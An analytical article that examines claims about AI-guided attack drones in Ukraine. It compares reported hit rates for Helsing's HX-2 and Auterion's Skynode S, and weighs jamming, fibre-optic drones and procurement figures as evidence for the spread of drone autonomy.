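Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that all 17 HX-2 drones launched in a secret trial at the Munster training area in October 2025 hit their targets. That December, General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, put the hit probability above 90 percent for both the HX-2 and the Virtus, a competing drone from Stark Defence. The 17 hits rule out a hit rate below 84 percent, but only for the conditions at Munster.

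A Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded a much lower hit rate of 36 percent, or five hits in 14 attempts, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Welt. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 65 percent. But a drone that hits 90 percent of the time would do this badly in only about one in a million series of 14 attempts, so bad luck can't explain the gap. Either conditions at the front were far harder than on the range, or the two sides counted differently.

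The press disagreed about the cause. Militarnyi's summary described mostly technical problems, including unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets. Defence24 blamed Russian jamming for the same 36 percent. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators. These explanations overlap, because jamming can make video unstable.

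Bloomberg had also seen a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's account of it, only 25 percent of the HX-2 drones in one Ukrainian regiment's front-line tests managed to launch. Helsing said it didn't know of the presentation, denied a high failure rate at take-off and called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". In Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Helsing claims rates at or close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 in which members of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that about 80 percent of the drones they launched hit their targets.

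A reporter from the German broadcaster DW watched an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk in the spring of 2026. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that the motor failed at the first launch. On the second try the drone took off, but clouds came in, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the flight. On its next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. The hit rate is 33 percent if counted over the three launch attempts, 50 percent over the two flights, or 100 percent over the one completed attack.

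Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about its current hit rate. The Bundeswehr completed live-warhead trials of the drone in mid-November 2026, but firm orders so far cover only its qualification (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). The procurement office said the trials completed a step toward first deliveries before the end of the year (Höller, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, 2026).

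The HX-2 uses Helsing's software, so its problems aren't direct evidence against Skynode S. Meier's 100 percent claim was also about combat, where the HX-2 did worst. But the dispute is a reason to ask for the full count of launches before accepting any hit rate above 90 percent.

### Who has checked Auterion's numbers?

No independent test of Auterion's hit rate appears to be public, and nobody seems to have challenged Meier's figures by name. The closest thing to an outside test is Gauntlet I, a Pentagon competition for cheap attack drones. Auterion was one of more than two dozen companies invited, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), and it won a production award, DroneXL reports. The award is good evidence that the system compares well with others, but like the Artemis sign-off, it doesn't show how many drones out of 100 will hit.

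Auterion itself seems to have published no new hit rate since 2024. When Auterion (2026) announced the 50,000-drone order in July, it promised "precision against moving and evasive targets" but gave no percentage. It listed a helicopter and a heavy flamethrower system among the confirmed targets of the Shrike, the SkyFall drone that will carry its kits. But those targets come from the Shrike's overall combat record, and the company doesn't attribute any of the hits to its guidance.

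In 2024 Auterion could reasonably have lacked the data for a reliable figure. But by July 2026 it had supplied about 40,000 units to Ukraine, a company representative told Breaking Defense (*Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs*, 2026). Records of 1,000 representative attacks would be enough to estimate a hit rate of 90 percent to within about two percentage points. Military secrecy may explain why no such figure is public, since Meier told Magill in September 2024 that he couldn't give precise details of the system's use in Ukraine. But he called the system "combat-proven" in the same interview, and his company had published a percentage three months earlier.

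## Is jamming really what drives drones toward autonomy?

Meier claims that jamming defeats piloted drones and that armies then buy guidance that works despite it. He could be right about this even if drones with that guidance hit their targets less often than he says.

### The strike at Borysivka

The best example supporting Meier's argument comes from *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which C. J. Chivers of The New York Times visited arms makers and front-line units over 18 months. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, a Ukrainian pilot had twice attacked warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding, but jammers had stopped both drones. Another pilot, known as Lipa, then tried a Bumblebee, the guided drone from Eric Schmidt's venture. He and his navigator picked a building, and Lipa flipped a switch to hand control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way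 down but kept steering and exploded against an outside wall.

This comparison is unusually close to fair because all three drones attacked the same place, and the link failed again on the third attempt, so a piloted drone would probably have failed too. But a warehouse is a large, stationary target, and it was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

Developers describe the same motive. Nazar Bigun, who ran a volunteer group that built 200 FPV drones a month, turned to guidance software after pilots told him that fewer attacks were succeeding. In 2024 he co-founded NORDA Dynamics, which makes a terminal guidance module. The module could at first steer a drone for the last 400 metres of an attack, and by the summer of 2025 for the last 2,000. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, says in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that Ukraine pursued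 its wider work on machine vision because it wanted drones that could still reach a target after losing the operator's signal.

Jamming wasn't the only thing stopping drones, though. Soldiers also strung mesh between poles and welded cages onto vehicles, and autonomy doesn't help a drone that hits a net.

### A cable instead of software

Jamming also led to the fibre-optic drone, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. The drone carries a spool of bare glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. A converter turns the video into light and sends it down the fibre, and the pilot's commands travel the other way.

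A fibre-optic cable protects more of the flight from jamming than terminal guidance does. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. Terminal guidance doesn't help that early in a flight, but a drone controlled through a cable keeps its connection.

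The drawbacks of fibre-optic control are mostly physical. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, the analyst Samuel Bendett explains that the weight makes the drone slower and easier to shoot down, and crews complain about the preparation time. Most units fly these drones 15 to 25 km, and some are working up to 50. A kink or uneven winding can ruin the fibre. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

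Neither fibre nor AI targeting is clearly cheaper. The price of a kilometre of Chinese fibre rose from $2.33 in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic*, so the fibre for a 20 km flight went from about $47 to $117. Winding and electronics cost extra. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence accelerator Brave1, put simple AI targeting at about $150 per drone in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Auterion's kits are much more expensive, at about $1,500 each based on the Pentagon's $50 million for 33,000 of them.

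The supply of optical fibre is a bigger worry. Ukraine makes none, and it destroyed Russia's only fibre factory with drones in 2025, so both armies now depend on China for it. Guidance modules partly share this problem, since CSIS notes that China also bans sales of important microelectronics to Ukraine.

### Who flies on fibre?

Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In under four months of 2026, it delivered more than 92 percent of that number, at about three times the 2025 monthly rate.

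In January 2026 the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Melnyk told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Procurement figures roughly match his estimate. Euromaidan Press reported in *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) that the agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, and the 374,000 fibre-optic drones equal about 16 percent of that. Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that the fibre-optic share in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent by September 2026. The rest of Ukraine's forces may have moved more slowly, but the Guard includes Lipa's brigade, so the force behind the Borysivka strike now relies mainly on fibre-optic drones.

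Russia was the first to adopt fibre-optic drones on a large scale, in 2024, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief admitted in January 2026 that his side was still catching up. In May, one Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region estimated that 90 percent of the Russian attack drones in his area used fibre (Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026)). In November, a Ukrainian presidential adviser reported that Russia was using more fibre-optic Molniya drones in several areas, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

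The spread of fibre-optic drones complicates Meier's argument. The Institute for the Study of War found that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both faced heavy jamming in 2024 and early 2025, had trouble making machine vision work, and scaled up fibre-optic drones instead. Jamming created a need for drones that radio noise can't stop, but autonomy was at first a less popular way to meet that need than fibre. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting".

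Demand for guidance can collapse even while the jamming continues. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian guidance company Twist Robotics, says Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024. By June, the month Auterion announced Skynode S, interest had fallen sharply. Sakharchuk blames another company for selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, so soldiers concluded the guidance didn't work. He has a motive to blame a competitor, but his account fits the wider complaint that soldiers had paid for AI upgrades, watched them fail and stopped buying.

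### Other reasons to automate

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials repeatedly told CSIS that their central goal is to take Ukrainian soldiers out of direct combat. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by February 2026 machines were holding more and more of the front line. But a shortage of infantry is mainly a reason to use unmanned machines, which can still have human pilots. When Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, people operated the machines by remote control.

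A shortage of pilots is a better reason for autonomy. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying takes many hours of practice. Meier's worry that Western armies can't quickly train 10,000 FPV pilots would apply equally without jamming. Fibre-optic control doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to fly the drone well.

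Meier has pointed out that trees, hills and the curve of the Earth also break radio links. NORDA's guidance is partly meant for when links are lost this way. A cable solves the same problem as far as it reaches, so blocked signals favour autonomy mainly on flights beyond that reach.

Software's clearest advantage over human pilots is the number of drones it could control. Human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, Euromaidan Press reports, while AI could in theory control hundreds. A fibre-optic drone needs a pilot's attention for the whole flight, so flying 100 at once takes about 100 pilots. Meier told Biggs that once a force has tens of thousands of drones, the difficulty is managing them, keeping them from colliding and coordinating their missions. He mentioned poor connections as one problem among several. He moved into interceptors in 2026 because cheap strike drones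 can exhaust even advanced air defences, a reason that has little to do with jamming.

If every jammer in Ukraine stopped working, much of the demand for terminal guidance on short-range FPV drones would probably disappear, because a good pilot with clear video could finish most of those attacks by hand. The demand for swarms would remain, because nobody would have more pilots than before. So Meier's claim that jamming pushes drones toward autonomy fits the product he launched in 2024 better than the swarms and interceptors he sells now.

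### How far has autonomy spread?

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, while its industry built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year. That would put the AI-enhanced share at around half a percent, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a purchase and the other is a year's output.

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. It counts terminal guidance as machine learning and reserves "AI" for more independent decisions. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3, a strike drone with automatic lock-on, swerve away from an armoured vehicle at the last moment and hit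 a pile of debris.

In December 2025, The New York Times reported that drones with autonomous features were in daily combat use. Drones under full human control were still "far more abundant" and caused most of the wounds. NORDA had by then supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules, enough for about 2 percent of the 2.4 million FPV drones that Ukraine's agency delivered that year. Other companies also sold guidance, so the true share of drones with it was higher, but nothing suggests that it was close to half.

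The software had improved in the meantime. In a NORDA test that Chivers watched, a drone chased a moving car for half an hour and the driver couldn't shake it. But the test was in daylight over open fields, with no trees or traffic in the way. Heorhii Volkov, a drone commander in Lipa's brigade, told Euromaidan Press that he found AI targeting most useful when the target was already burning. He said that trees confuse it and that it can mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle.

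In July 2026 Axe argued that AI guidance had become widespread, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then in 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to about 240 km from the front. This conflicts less with the earlier reports than it seems to, because tens of thousands of guided FPV drones are still a small part of an output in the millions. "Large scale" is also a loose term. Sakharchuk dates large-scale use to March 2024 and Axe to 2025, while the Institute for the Study of War had seen none by June 2025.

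The middle-strike drones are better evidence for Meier. Ukraine builds only tens of thousands of them a year, so a modest number of kits could equip a large share. They also fly several times farther than the longest fibre-optic cables reach, so fibre isn't an option for them. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 km, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars. Meier's argument therefore seems strongest at ranges too long for a cable.

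*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both armies were using AI-powered drones by October 2026, and that President Zelenskyy had warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. His forecast goes well beyond the guidance that Meier described in 2024.

### What has Auterion sold?

Auterion (2025) announced its first very large order, 33,000 kits for Ukraine, on 28 July 2025. News reports disagree about the kits' purpose. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that they were primarily for interceptors, to stop Russia's Shahed attack drones. Katsimon (2025), in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*, summarised the same report and also said the kits would help counter Russian drone attacks.

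The company's release describes "strike kits" that turn manually operated drones into autonomous weapons, and it never mentions interceptors. A year later, Meier was still calling interceptors a new direction. The kits were therefore almost certainly meant for strike drones, though Ukrainian units may have fitted some to interceptors.

Katsimon also reports that Meier promised all 33,000 by the end of 2025, while the release said only that shipments would start that year. They had probably arrived by July 2026, since Auterion had supplied about 40,000 units by then. Meier had called the 2025 order more than ten times the size of everything before it, which implies roughly 3,000 earlier units and a total of about 36,000.

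The second large order, for 50,000 Shrike drones with Skynode S, began to reach Ukraine in July 2026 and is worth $100 million to Auterion. The company says only that a European NATO country is paying. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who identified the country as Germany. Breaking Defense described the order as "more than double" the earlier 40,000 units. That is true of the new total of 90,000, but the order itself is only a quarter larger than the earlier one.

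The joint venture with Airlogix builds larger drones. In February, Auterion told Janes that the venture planned to make more than 5,000 a year. In April, Auterion (2026) announced a German contract for "thousands" of them. Lunden (2026), in *Airlogix and Auterion bag $300M AI-guided heavy strike drone deal*, puts the contract's total at more than 5,000. Both figures can be right if the contract takes up about one year of planned production. Deliveries had started by September.

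Meier told Biggs in July that Auterion's total for the year was more than 100,000 systems. The Shrike and Airlogix orders account for about 55,000 of those. The rest may include kits from the 2025 order that shipped late, or sales to other countries, but Meier didn't break the figure down.

These orders are good evidence that governments want guided drones, but much weaker evidence that the drones work, because governments sign the contracts before most of the drones have flown. The customers also have other motives. The Pentagon and Germany were paying for weapons that Ukrainians would use, and the Airlogix deal gives Germany a drone industry. The orders also don't show that jamming was the reason for buying, since Auterion advertised a future swarming upgrade for the Shrike as well.

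Purchases by the soldiers who fly the drones would be more convincing evidence, and units do buy some fibre-optic drones themselves. Ihor Raikov, a drone chief in Lipa's brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply covers at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones that units need. The units get the rest through online marketplaces, from their own budgets or with soldiers' own money.
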